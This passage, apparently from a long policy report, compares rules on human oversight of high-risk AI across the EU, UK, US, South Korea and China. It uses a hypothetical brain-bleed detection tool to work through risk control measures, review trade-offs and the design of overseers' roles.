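Standards for human oversight are further behind. The standards bodies had planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight together in the first part of a "trustworthiness framework". Of these three topics, only logging appears in the title of the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), so a provider should not count on the draft to show compliance with Article 14.

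To save time, the standards bodies decided that a draft that does well in the comment round can skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this procedure exceptional and temporary. Comments from that round go into the next version, so a serious flaw spotted by an expert may remain in the first edition, which providers will use to prepare for 2027 and 2028.

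A gap in the standards can also force some manufacturers to pay for an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid this assessment by following harmonised standards. For high-risk products, the amended AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (the Commission's substitute for them), that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include human oversight, so a manufacturer could not avoid outside assessment if no standard or specification covered oversight.

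### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

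The AI Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying to a decision when a human is really involved in it, and the person affected then loses the article's protections. A bank that rejects loan applications automatically has to offer each applicant a human review. If it employs someone to approve every rejection, it can argue that it has no obligations to applicants under Article 22, so it matters a great deal how involved that employee really is.

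Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who confirms rejections without opening the files doesn't count as human involvement.

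In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores and left lending decisions to banks. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An earlier automated result can therefore count as a decision even when a human makes the final one, if that result has in effect determined the outcome.

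It is uncertain how far this applies to medicine. A doctor who receives a "clear" result also sees the patient, knows the symptoms and can order another scan, which suggests real involvement. But if the emergency department sent home nearly every patient whose scan the tool had cleared, a patient with a missed bleed could argue that the tool had made the decision. The hospital's records of how often doctors departed from the tool's result would be important evidence for either side.

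The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Its paper, EDPS (2025), lists flawed assumptions about human review, including that automation does not influence human judgement and that systems will hand over to people in unusual situations. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so an applicant could not rely on it as law, but it would help explain to a court why a reviewer's signature is weak evidence of meaningful review.

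### How the UK changed the rule

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make most decisions that significantly affect people by machine alone if they inform those people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, called this a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

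A lender therefore no longer needs a human to review a decision before it is made, only afterwards if the applicant asks. Significant decisions that rely on health data can still be fully automated only with the patient's explicit consent or on a narrow basis in law and the public interest. A British hospital that let the bleed tool discharge patients by itself would face nearly the same prohibition as before.

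The ICO has been working out what "meaningful" human involvement requires, and on 31 March it began consulting on draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A legal article from Chambers explains to employers that the ICO expects a person to be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and to have authority to change the outcome. On this reading, a senior radiologist who audits last week's results may improve the service but is not involved in last week's decisions, because the audit comes after they took effect.

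In a draft impact assessment from May 2026, the ICO cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Someone judging a British system should therefore look at what reviewers actually do before accepting that the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on high-risk AI. The nearest equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which contains the White House Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 instructions to federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety.

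Unlike Article 22, the memorandum covers high-impact AI with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot escape it just by adding a reviewer. Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results. They must also assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight, a way to appeal and, where practicable, a fail-safe. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop using a system that doesn't comply.

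An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement of the memorandum in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum also gives members of the public no right to sue. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to follow it when using the bleed tool, but a private hospital would not. The Food and Drug Administration regulates such software as a medical device in both.

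California defines the human's role in more detail than most. Its privacy regulations apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing and employment. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who sees only a score of 42 out of 100 and clicks "reject" does not meet these requirements. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

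Those conditions cover knowledge and power, two of the four requirements that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. They do not address whether the recruiter has enough time or any reason to disagree with the software, but they give an investigator specific things to ask about, which the word "meaningful" alone does not.

Another California law, in force since January 2025, specifies who the human decision-maker must be. When a health insurer denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity, a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, rather than software, must make the decision. The law also requires periodic review of the software's performance. It sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, so a physician could in principle sign hundreds of denials in a day.

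Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that American policymakers often treat a human in the loop as the default safeguard in both federal and state proposals. Spatola questions the assumption that accountability remains intact as long as somebody reviews the output. Of the American rules described here, M-25-21 depends least on that assumption because it also requires testing and monitoring of the system itself.

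### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it defines a category of AI by sector and effect. This "high-impact" category includes AI used in medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. The duties fall on AI business operators, meaning companies that develop AI or offer products or services using it. They must have a risk management plan, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep records and provide for human management and supervision.

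The penalties are mild. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), less than a large company would spend to employ one reviewer for a year. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines, so in the near term Korean companies are more likely to receive a corrective order than a fine.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is guidance and binds nobody by itself. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released it on 15 September 2025. The framework calls for human control at critical points in a system's operation. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European readers, describes five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". A system's level depends on where it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed.

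Scale matters more in China's framework than in the EU's categories. A bleed tool has the same classification under the AI Act whether it is used in one clinic or a thousand hospitals, but its grade in China could depend on how widely it is used. The earlier version of the framework addressed developers, users and others separately, whereas the new one gives recommendations for each stage of a system's life, which makes it harder to tell from the framework alone who should provide the human control. National standards may clarify this, and SESEC reports that TC260 is already developing one on how to classify and grade AI applications.

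### Official doubts about the human in the loop

Some official bodies now question the safeguard these rules rely on. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that existing law does not adequately protect people from harm by AI. The inquiry took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement, and it asked the government to strengthen the data protection rules.

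According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. This standard is demanding. For example, a radiologist who opens a scan with a red box already drawn around a suspected bleed cannot easily form the view they would have formed without it. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act in the time available. Crick also says that the patient or applicant may not know that AI played any part, and so has no reason to challenge the decision.

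The committee also objected to where British law places responsibility. The laws that could cover AI apply mainly when somebody deploys it, so they burden users more than designers. Regulators have no power to test systems before release or to block them. If the bleed tool had a flaw that only its provider could find, the hospital might still be held responsible. The committee proposed an AI Bill with duties along the whole supply chain, a new regulator and prior approval for high-risk systems.

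It would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to "evade effective human control", according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). These are all recommendations, so they do not bind British providers, although a provider planning several years ahead might prepare for them.

In February 2026, firms told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as their use of AI grew (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). By May, officials of the Bank and of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, were saying that checking individual outputs is inadequate and that it matters more for someone to remain accountable for the whole process (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop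 as AI governance tool*).

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members named a human in the loop as one useful feature, alongside auditable documentation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. These are the views of the forum's members, not Bank policy, but they suggest that the industry still expects to use human reviewers as one safeguard among several.

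The committee and the financial officials agree that a reviewer's presence proves little, but they draw different conclusions, partly because they protect different things. A financial regulator is concerned with whether a bank as a whole is sound, and a bank can survive some wrong decisions if someone senior monitors the overall number of errors and corrects the process. A human rights committee is concerned with the person whose application the bank wrongly refused, who gains little from an executive's accountability for overall results. For systems that handle millions of small transactions, the regulators' approach is probably the only workable one. Where a single error can deprive someone of a home or a life, accountability for the whole process is still necessary, but it cannot replace a person who can change the decision in time.

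### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must comply | Human control | Testing | Force and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Tests before release; declared accuracy | Binding, with fines; 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | Monitoring in use | Binding, with fines; same dates |
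| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide about people using personal data | Human intervention on request where a solely automated decision rests on contract or consent | None in the article | Binding, with fines; since May 2018 |
| UK data protection law as amended in 2025 | The same, in the UK | Human intervention on request; tighter limits for health and other sensitive data | None in the provisions on automated decisions | Binding, with fines; since 5 February 2026 |
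| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | Suitable oversight and intervention; a fail-safe where practicable | Tests before deployment, impact assessment, monitoring | Binding on agencies, with waivers; practices due by April 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Larger businesses making significant decisions about consumers or workers | A reviewer who meets three conditions, if the business claims human involvement | Risk assessment | Binding, with fines; 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
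| California health insurance law | Health insurers | A licensed professional decides on medical necessity | Periodic review of performance | Binding; since January 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of high-impact AI and companies offering services with it | Human management and supervision | Risk management plan | Binding, with small fines after a grace period; since 22 January 2026 |
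| China's Framework 2.0 | Nobody is bound; addressed to those who develop and use AI | Human control at critical points | Recommendations for each stage of the life cycle | Guidance; since 15 September 2025 |

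## Choosing risk control measures

A provider of a high-risk system has to keep adding measures until the remaining risk can be judged acceptable. Article 9 of the AI Act lists the steps briefly. The standard ISO 14971, which medical device manufacturers have used since 2000, describes them in much more detail. Providers of recruitment software have no such experience and may benefit from borrowing the method, although it needs changes where the harm is to rights rather than health.

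### The procedure, step by step

The provider writes down the intended purpose, then lists how people are likely to use the tool, including foreseeable misuse. Van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (2022) that misuse can be accidental or deliberate. A tired doctor may open the wrong patient's result, and a small hospital may knowingly run the bleed tool on children because it has no children's radiologist. Doctors may also take "clear" to mean that nothing is wrong with the head, although the tool looks only for blood and would not detect a skull fracture. Sabotage usually falls outside the procedure, but a provider can foresee that hackers will attack hospital software.

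Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The provider cannot fix a shortage of radiologists, for example, but it must consider its customers' likely training and working conditions. It should therefore not design a tool that is safe only in a fully staffed department.

Next, the provider estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Van Vroonhoven suggests splitting the likelihood into the probability that a hazardous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. With the bleed tool, doctors receive a wrong "clear" result on 50 of 10,000 scans, or 0.5%. If one in five of those patients suffered lasting damage, the probability of that harm would be 0.1% per scan, or ten patients a year. The split helps in choosing measures, because retraining the model lowers the first probability, while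 keeping patients under observation for a few hours lowers the second. The provider must also estimate milder harms, because a mild harm that happens often can be a larger risk than a severe but rare one.

The provider must set the acceptable level of risk before testing, because the European Commission's text of Article 9(8) requires tests to use predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, such as a maximum share of missed bleeds. If a provider learned that its tool misses 5% of bleeds and then set the limit at 5%, the tool would pass automatically. ISO 14971 makes top management responsible for the policy on acceptable risk, and the plan for each device turns that policy into criteria. Many manufacturers use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity that marks each combination as acceptable, unacceptable or in need of further work. Van Vroonhoven warns that the matrix alone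 is not enough, because the criteria must also reflect regulations, standards and the state of the art. Otherwise a manufacturer could rate a rare death as acceptable even though its competitors had all found a way to prevent it.

After choosing measures, the provider checks that they are in place and that they work, and then estimates the residual risk. If the risk is still too high and no further measure is practicable, ISO 14971 allows the manufacturer to weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it. Article 9 does not provide for this weighing, so it is unclear how far the 950 bleeds the tool finds can count in favour of accepting the 50 it misses.

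The provider must also check whether a measure creates new risks. If the bleed tool starts to reject blurred scans, it will prevent some wrong results. But confused patients with head injuries are the least able to lie still, so the patients who most need a quick answer may wait longest. Risks that are each acceptable can also add up, and one measure may have to control several of them. For example, a night radiologist who is the hospital's safeguard against both missed bleeds and software failure cannot reread cleared scans and stand in for the tool at the same time.

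### Design first, then safeguards, then information

Article 9(5) puts the measures in order. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must then add safeguards against risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training. ISO 14971 has the same order, and the examples in van Vroonhoven come mostly from hardware: a device that cannot be reused, a cover over electrical parts, a warning about high voltage. The draft European standard on AI risk management from CEN-CENELEC also has a clause on this hierarchy.

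The measures are in this order because a good measure depends on as few people as possible doing the right thing. A needle that locks after one use protects every patient however busy the nurse is, while a warning protects patients only if the nurse reads it, remembers it and has time to follow it.

Most design changes to an AI system reduce a risk without eliminating it, because even a retrained model makes mistakes. To eliminate a risk, the provider usually has to remove a function. For example, the bleed tool could move suspected bleeds to the top of the worklist and display nothing on the other scans. Doctors would then have no "clear" result to rely on, although some might come to treat the absence of a flag as one.

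Where human review ranks in this order depends on who ensures it happens. If the software holds back each result until a radiologist signs it, the provider has built in a safeguard. If the instructions tell the hospital to have someone reread the scans the tool cleared, the provider has only supplied information, which is the weakest kind of measure, and its effect depends on whether the hospital can find the staff. ISO 14971 treats a statement that the tool misses 5% of bleeds as disclosure of residual risk rather than as a control measure, because it doesn't tell anyone what to do.

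Even a built-in human review ranks below design changes. Reviewers overlook errors and, as Gaube and colleagues note, can introduce errors and biases of their own. They also take as long to review the thousandth scan as the first, whereas a better model improves every scan at little extra cost. Because the provider pays for design changes and the hospital pays for reviewers, the provider would be tempted to leave the problem to its customers if the order of measures were not fixed.

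Many organisations seem to choose human oversight first. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers and deployers in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits, and found that they relied strongly on human oversight as a general remedy. In most cases it was unclear why they had chosen their measures and whether anyone had tested them. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, well before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applied, so the findings describe common practice and are not evidence of breaches.

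Human review is still the best choice when the reviewer has information that the system cannot access. For example, a doctor can see that a patient with a "clear" scan is becoming drowsy. Review also works well when there are few cases to check and the errors are easy to see, as with the false alarms among the tool's 1,850 flags. It may be the only option when cases vary too much for anyone to write a rule, or when the person affected has a right to be heard. It can also protect patients while the provider works on a redesign, as long as somebody sets a date for it.

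### The main kinds of measure

Restricting use is often the cheapest measure and among the most reliable. The provider can limit the bleed tool to adults and have the software refuse to scan patients whose recorded age is under 18, but children then lose any benefit the tool would have brought them.

Changes to the data or the model reduce errors at their source. One deployer that FRA interviewed removes job applicants' addresses, which can reveal social class, and uses the distance to the workplace instead. A recruitment expert described testing such changes by trying to predict an applicant's gender from the remaining data. If the prediction succeeds, the data still reveal gender. The expert added that correcting one bias may bring out another, especially for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as women from a migrant background. A provider therefore has to repeat its tests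 for every group after each correction.

A system can also abstain when it is uncertain. The bleed tool could return "unable to assess" and pass the scan to a radiologist. This works only if its confidence scores are well calibrated. A well-calibrated tool is right about nine in ten of the scans on which it is 90% confident. A badly calibrated tool may be highly confident about bleeds it misses, and it will not abstain on those. Buscemi and colleagues include calibration among their tests.

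Filters check what goes into a system and what comes out, so an organisation can add them without changing the model. An input filter could stop the bleed tool from processing a chest scan. An output filter on a hospital chatbot could block any answer that contains a drug dose and refer the patient to a pharmacist. But a filter that looks for milligrams may let through "take two of the white tablets", and a stricter one may block harmless answers.

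Access limits control who can use a system or a function. A hospital can restrict accounts to staff who have completed training, and the developer of a general-purpose model can reserve risky functions for customers whose identity it has checked. These limits help keep out strangers and untrained staff but do little to prevent honest mistakes by authorised users.

In human review, a person checks outputs, for instance a caseworker who reads every proposed refusal of benefits before it goes out. Some of FRA's interviewees went further and allowed staff not to use the system when they considered it unreliable. This requires a manual process that the organisation can fall back on. Buscemi and colleagues propose that an assessor check that a system can hand control to a human after a failure. If the bleed tool fails at night, the radiologists have to decide for themselves which scans to read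 first, so the hospital needs enough radiologists on duty who are still used to working without the tool.

Logging makes other risk control measures possible, though it prevents no harm by itself. If an update to the bleed tool turns out to be faulty, the hospital can use the log to find the affected scans and call those patients back. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, describes a draft international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for use alongside a risk management system. Logging needs risk management because someone has to decide which events are worth recording. For example, if a patient goes home with a bleed, the hospital can't learn why from a log that includes the tool's answer but not whether a doctor opened the scan.

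### How two general frameworks arrange the measures

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, divides risk management into four functions. An organisation sets policies and responsibilities under "govern", describes the context and identifies risks under "map", and assesses those risks under "measure". Most control measures come under "manage", where the organisation decides whether to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept each risk. Under the framework, the organisation should also consider alternatives that do not use AI. For example, a hospital could spend the same money on another radiologist.

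ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. An annex lists controls on subjects such as data, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle and supplier relations. The organisation compares its own controls with the list and must justify leaving out any listed control. An outside auditor can certify the management system, whereas no certificate exists for the NIST framework.

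Unlike Article 9(5), neither framework ranks design above human review, so a hospital could follow either one and still rely mainly on tired reviewers. Buscemi and colleagues find that the NIST framework does not match the EU's legal duties and that ISO/IEC 42001 contains no procedures for checking compliance with the Act. According to ETUC, ISO/IEC 42001 is not intended to become a harmonised standard under the Act, so a certificate creates no presumption that a provider complies. A separate draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, is the candidate for that role. It did not win enough support from national members in the consultation that closed in January 2026, which drew 1,288 comments.

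### Two ways to find more bleeds

Suppose the provider and the hospital want to reduce the 50 missed bleeds a year. In option A, a doctor rereads all 8,150 scans that the tool cleared. At 3 minutes each, this takes about 408 hours a year. If the doctor catches 60% of the missed bleeds, 20 remain.

Option B lowers the tool's alarm threshold. The tool scores each scan for the probability of a bleed and flags every scan that scores above the threshold. At the lower threshold it finds 98% of the bleeds, so this option also leaves 20 missed. False alarms double to 1,800, and doctors have 930 more flagged scans to read, which takes about 47 hours.

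| | Today | Option A: reread cleared scans | Option B: lower the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged scans | 1,850 | 1,850 | 2,780 |
| False alarms from the tool | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 51% | 51% | 35% |
| Extra reading time per year | None | 408 hours | 47 hours |
| Extra time per additional bleed found | None | 13.6 hours | 1.6 hours |

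Option B looks much better, provided doctors treat the additional flags as carefully as the old ones. It is a design change, which Article 9(5) puts first, and it takes about a ninth of the time. But under option B nearly two flags in three are false, up from just under half today, and people who hear many false alarms may start to ignore alarms. If this alarm fatigue led doctors to dismiss 30 of the 980 correct flags, or about 3%, the hospital would be back at 50 missed bleeds.

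More false alarms could also have the opposite effect. FRA's list of measures in use includes setting a higher level of false positives so that staff do not trust the system too much. Only a trial would show which effect is stronger in this hospital. The provider could also put the 930 additional scans in a separate list marked "uncertain". The original flags would then be right as often as before, and doctors would have less reason to start ignoring them.

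Option A also depends on a doubtful number. A doctor who finds nothing in scan after scan may not keep catching 60% of the missed bleeds, and if the rate fell to 30%, the hospital would still miss 35. The doctor will also suspect bleeds in some healthy patients, which the table does not count. If the reread happens the next day, some patients will already have gone home.

The two options may also differ in how much harm they prevent, even though both leave 20 bleeds missed. The lower threshold in option B catches bleeds that the tool almost flagged, and these may not be in the same patients as the bleeds a doctor can see under option A. If the doctor tends to catch the large bleeds and the lower threshold picks up mostly small ones, option A could prevent more deaths.

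The hospital could also do both. After option B, the tool clears 7,220 scans, and rereading them takes 361 hours. Adding the 47 hours for the additional flags brings the total to 408 hours, the same as option A alone, because doctors read the same 8,150 scans either way. If they still caught 60% of what the tool missed, only 8 bleeds would remain. They would probably catch fewer, since the bleeds that a more sensitive tool misses may be harder for anyone to see. But a hospital willing to spend the hours on option A has little reason not to lower the threshold first. It can then decide whether to stop at 20 missed bleeds or spend about 30 hours of a doctor's time on catching each of the next 12.

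### Who may accept the remaining risk

Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice, the provider judges first. Under ISO 14971, the provider's top management sets the policy on acceptable risk, and people with the appropriate authority sign the final report. An outside assessor or a public authority may later disagree, and the hospital decides separately whether to use a tool with this much residual risk.

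Lawyers disagree about whether providers may consider cost when choosing risk control measures. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) criticised the Commission's original proposal, which would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The paper argued that nobody would know when to stop, because there is always another measure to take. Earlier, when the Commission insisted that medical device manufacturers reduce risks without considering cost, the assessors' industry group reported uncertainty about where to stop, and some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. The paper suggested the British test "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may omit only measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

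The final Act requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", a phrase from the European Parliament's draft. It omits the Parliament's condition that the risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* nevertheless interprets the final text as a version of the British test. Other parts of Article 9 give this reading some support, since they refer to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce and to an appropriate balance between measures. On a stricter reading, a provider may refuse a design change only if the change is technically impossible.

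Option B passes under either interpretation, provided that alarm fatigue does not cancel its benefit. Rereading the remaining 7,220 scans is harder to judge. It is a safeguard rather than a design change, so the Act requires it only "where appropriate". If a doctor's hour costs €100, each of the 12 additional bleeds costs about €3,000 to find, which is hardly out of proportion to a life. The hospital could argue more convincingly that the same doctors could save more patients elsewhere. That may well be true, but the hospital should record the argument and its figures so that others can check them.

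Fraser and Bello y Villarino also doubt that companies should settle such questions themselves, because companies gain by resolving every uncertainty in favour of lower costs. Standards bodies seem little better to them, since technology industry insiders with little experience of human rights dominate these bodies. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) likewise finds that these bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret rights. Deferring to the state of the art does not solve the problem, because the draft CEN-CENELEC standard equates it with generally accepted good practice, which can get worse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, which they attribute to competition with OpenAI.

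Leaving the first judgement to providers makes practical sense because somebody has to decide before the first sale, the provider knows the product best, and no regulator could set a figure for every product. A regulator can still specify which considerations count and set outer limits, and people who bear the risk can comment before the provider fixes its criteria. The Parliament's draft would have involved experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, but the final Article 9 does not mention them. Even so, a hospital can consult patients' representatives before it accepts 20 missed bleeds a year on patients' behalf.

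### Harms that do not fit a score

Multiplying likelihood by severity works reasonably well for brain damage but is harder to apply to harms to rights. Teichmann asks how much bias or intrusion into privacy could be an "acceptable" residual risk. A total score can also hide an injustice. Suppose most of the 20 remaining missed bleeds were in patients from one ethnic group because the training data contained few of their scans. The hospital's score would be the same as if the misses were spread evenly, but these patients would be getting worse care because of their ethnicity, and better results for everyone else would not make up for that.

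The law on fundamental rights also uses a different test. As FRA explains, an interference with a right becomes a violation when it is unjustified, and courts decide whether it is justified. An organisation can avoid the interference or limit it to what it can justify. For example, an office that needs to call someone back may store the phone number, but it should delete the number when it no longer needs it. Keeping the number longer is unjustified even if a leak is very unlikely.

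Yet giving up on estimates of severity and likelihood would probably make things worse. A provider faces many possible harms and has to decide which to tackle first, and FRA itself expects providers and deployers to consider how severe and how likely a violation would be. None of the providers and deployers it interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks. With even an imperfect method, they would at least have to consider the other rights.

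The objection is right that a provider should first ask whether it can justify an interference at all. If it cannot, it should reject the design. Likelihood and severity can then help to rank the remaining risks, as long as the provider estimates them for the people affected and not only for the average user. One of FRA's examples is a transcription tool that may be less accurate when a disability distorts someone's voice. Such errors may be rare across all benefits applicants, but they may occur in every conversation with an applicant who has a severe speech impairment. The benefits office should offer that person a human note-taker, however accurate the tool is on average.

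The draft CEN-CENELEC standard includes an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights. The annex is informative, so a provider could comply with the standard without following it.

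## Designing the job of the person in control

A hospital that relies on human review has to make it a job with hours, tools and powers. Under the AI Act, whose high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, the provider must supply a system that gives overseers the five abilities listed in Article 14(4), "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 leaves the deployer, here the hospital, to choose and support the overseers. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The chart names the overseer, but an assessor can't tell from it whether that person would catch a bleed that the system missed.

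### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

An overseer must understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unusually. Gaube and colleagues list conditions in which head-scan tools may do badly, including patient movement, changes left by surgery, calcium deposits and unfamiliar scanners. The provider should display a warning when a scan meets one of these conditions, because few radiologists will remember the manual during a night shift. The hospital should add what it learns about its own scanners and patients, and assign someone to monitor the number of flags. The bleed tool raises about five a day, so a day without any may mean that scans are no longer reaching it. The hospital has not met this requirement if its radiologists cannot say which bleeds the tool tends to miss, or if an outage lasts for days before anyone reports it.

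The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. This requirement is modest, because people can know about the bias and still give in to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which the provider or the hospital can change. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) considers the bias most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. These conditions fit a night shift in emergency radiology. The provider can show the tool's level of confidence in each result, and the hospital can show radiologists the scans on which they and the tool made the same mistake. A high rate of agreement with the tool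 proves little, because the tool is right on about nine scans in ten. An assessor should count how often the radiologist agreed with the tool on the scans it got wrong.

The overseer has to know what the tool's output means. The provider has to check that the tool's probability scores are well calibrated. It should also check the coloured overlays that mark suspicious areas, since Gaube and colleagues warn that these can mislead. "No bleed detected" would be safer wording than "clear", which some doctors may take to rule out a fracture as well. The hospital has to make sure the emergency department sees the same wording as the radiologist. An assessor can show several doctors the same result for the same patient and ask what they would do next. If one would send the patient home and another would order a second scan, the display or the training needs improvement.

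Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal is the hardest to build because the correction has to reach everyone who saw the original result. In a hospital, that includes the doctor who has just discharged the patient. The hospital has to give overseers this authority in writing, so that a junior radiologist doesn't need a consultant's permission to disagree with the software. An assessor can check whether overseers can use it in practice by timing how long it takes to accept a result and how long it takes to override one. It would be a warning sign if accepting took one click and overriding required a form with five fields.

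Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system or stop it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. A safe state for a factory press might be a raised ram, but it is less obvious for the bleed tool. If the tool stops halfway through the night, the scans it hasn't read must not sit at the bottom of the worklist as though it had cleared them. The provider should have the software label them "not assessed" and put the list back in order of arrival.

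The hospital decides who may stop the tool. In Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example, the reporting radiologists can override single results and hide the tool's output, but only senior staff can suspend it. This works well by day. At three in the morning, a radiologist who sees the tool mark several scans with obvious bleeds as clear can protect the patients on that worklist but cannot suspend the tool, so colleagues elsewhere in the hospital will go on relying on it. The hospital could let anyone on duty suspend the tool and require a senior radiologist to restart it. Unless night staff have practised stopping the tool, the hospital will not know whether they can.

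### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) also requires two people to separately confirm a match in remote biometric identification, for example when cameras match a visitor's face to a watch list. Under Recital 73, as given on the AI Act Documents website, the two may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. It may be enough for the system to log their checks automatically.

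The second check is useful only if it is independent. A guard who sees "confirmed by a colleague" beside the two photographs has a reason to agree before looking at the faces, so the provider should hide the first answer until the second person has entered theirs. Two confirmations entered at the same workstation within a second of each other would suggest that one person made both.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception has a practical basis, since a small border post may have only one officer on duty. But it also removes the check in some of the places where mistakes do the most harm, because a false match can lead to an innocent traveller being detained. The five abilities in Article 14(4) still apply in these cases.

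### Handing over control

People also need a reliable way to pass control to one another and to take it back from a machine. The technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) gives guidance on this. It uses the term "controller" for the person or other external agent, such as a separate safety program, that exercises control. The controller acts through control points, for example a switch or a software function.

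In a transfer of control, one controller releases the control points and another takes them over. The transfer can include a confirmation. Suppose the evening radiologist logs off at eight and the night radiologist logs on at twenty past. Both have followed the software's procedure, but nobody could have stopped the AI tool during those twenty minutes. A safer design would leave control with the evening radiologist until the night radiologist confirms taking over.

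The same gap can occur with a single scan. When the tool rejects a blurred image and puts it on a shared worklist, nobody is responsible for it until a radiologist opens it. The provider could add an alert that sounds if no one accepts the scan within five minutes.

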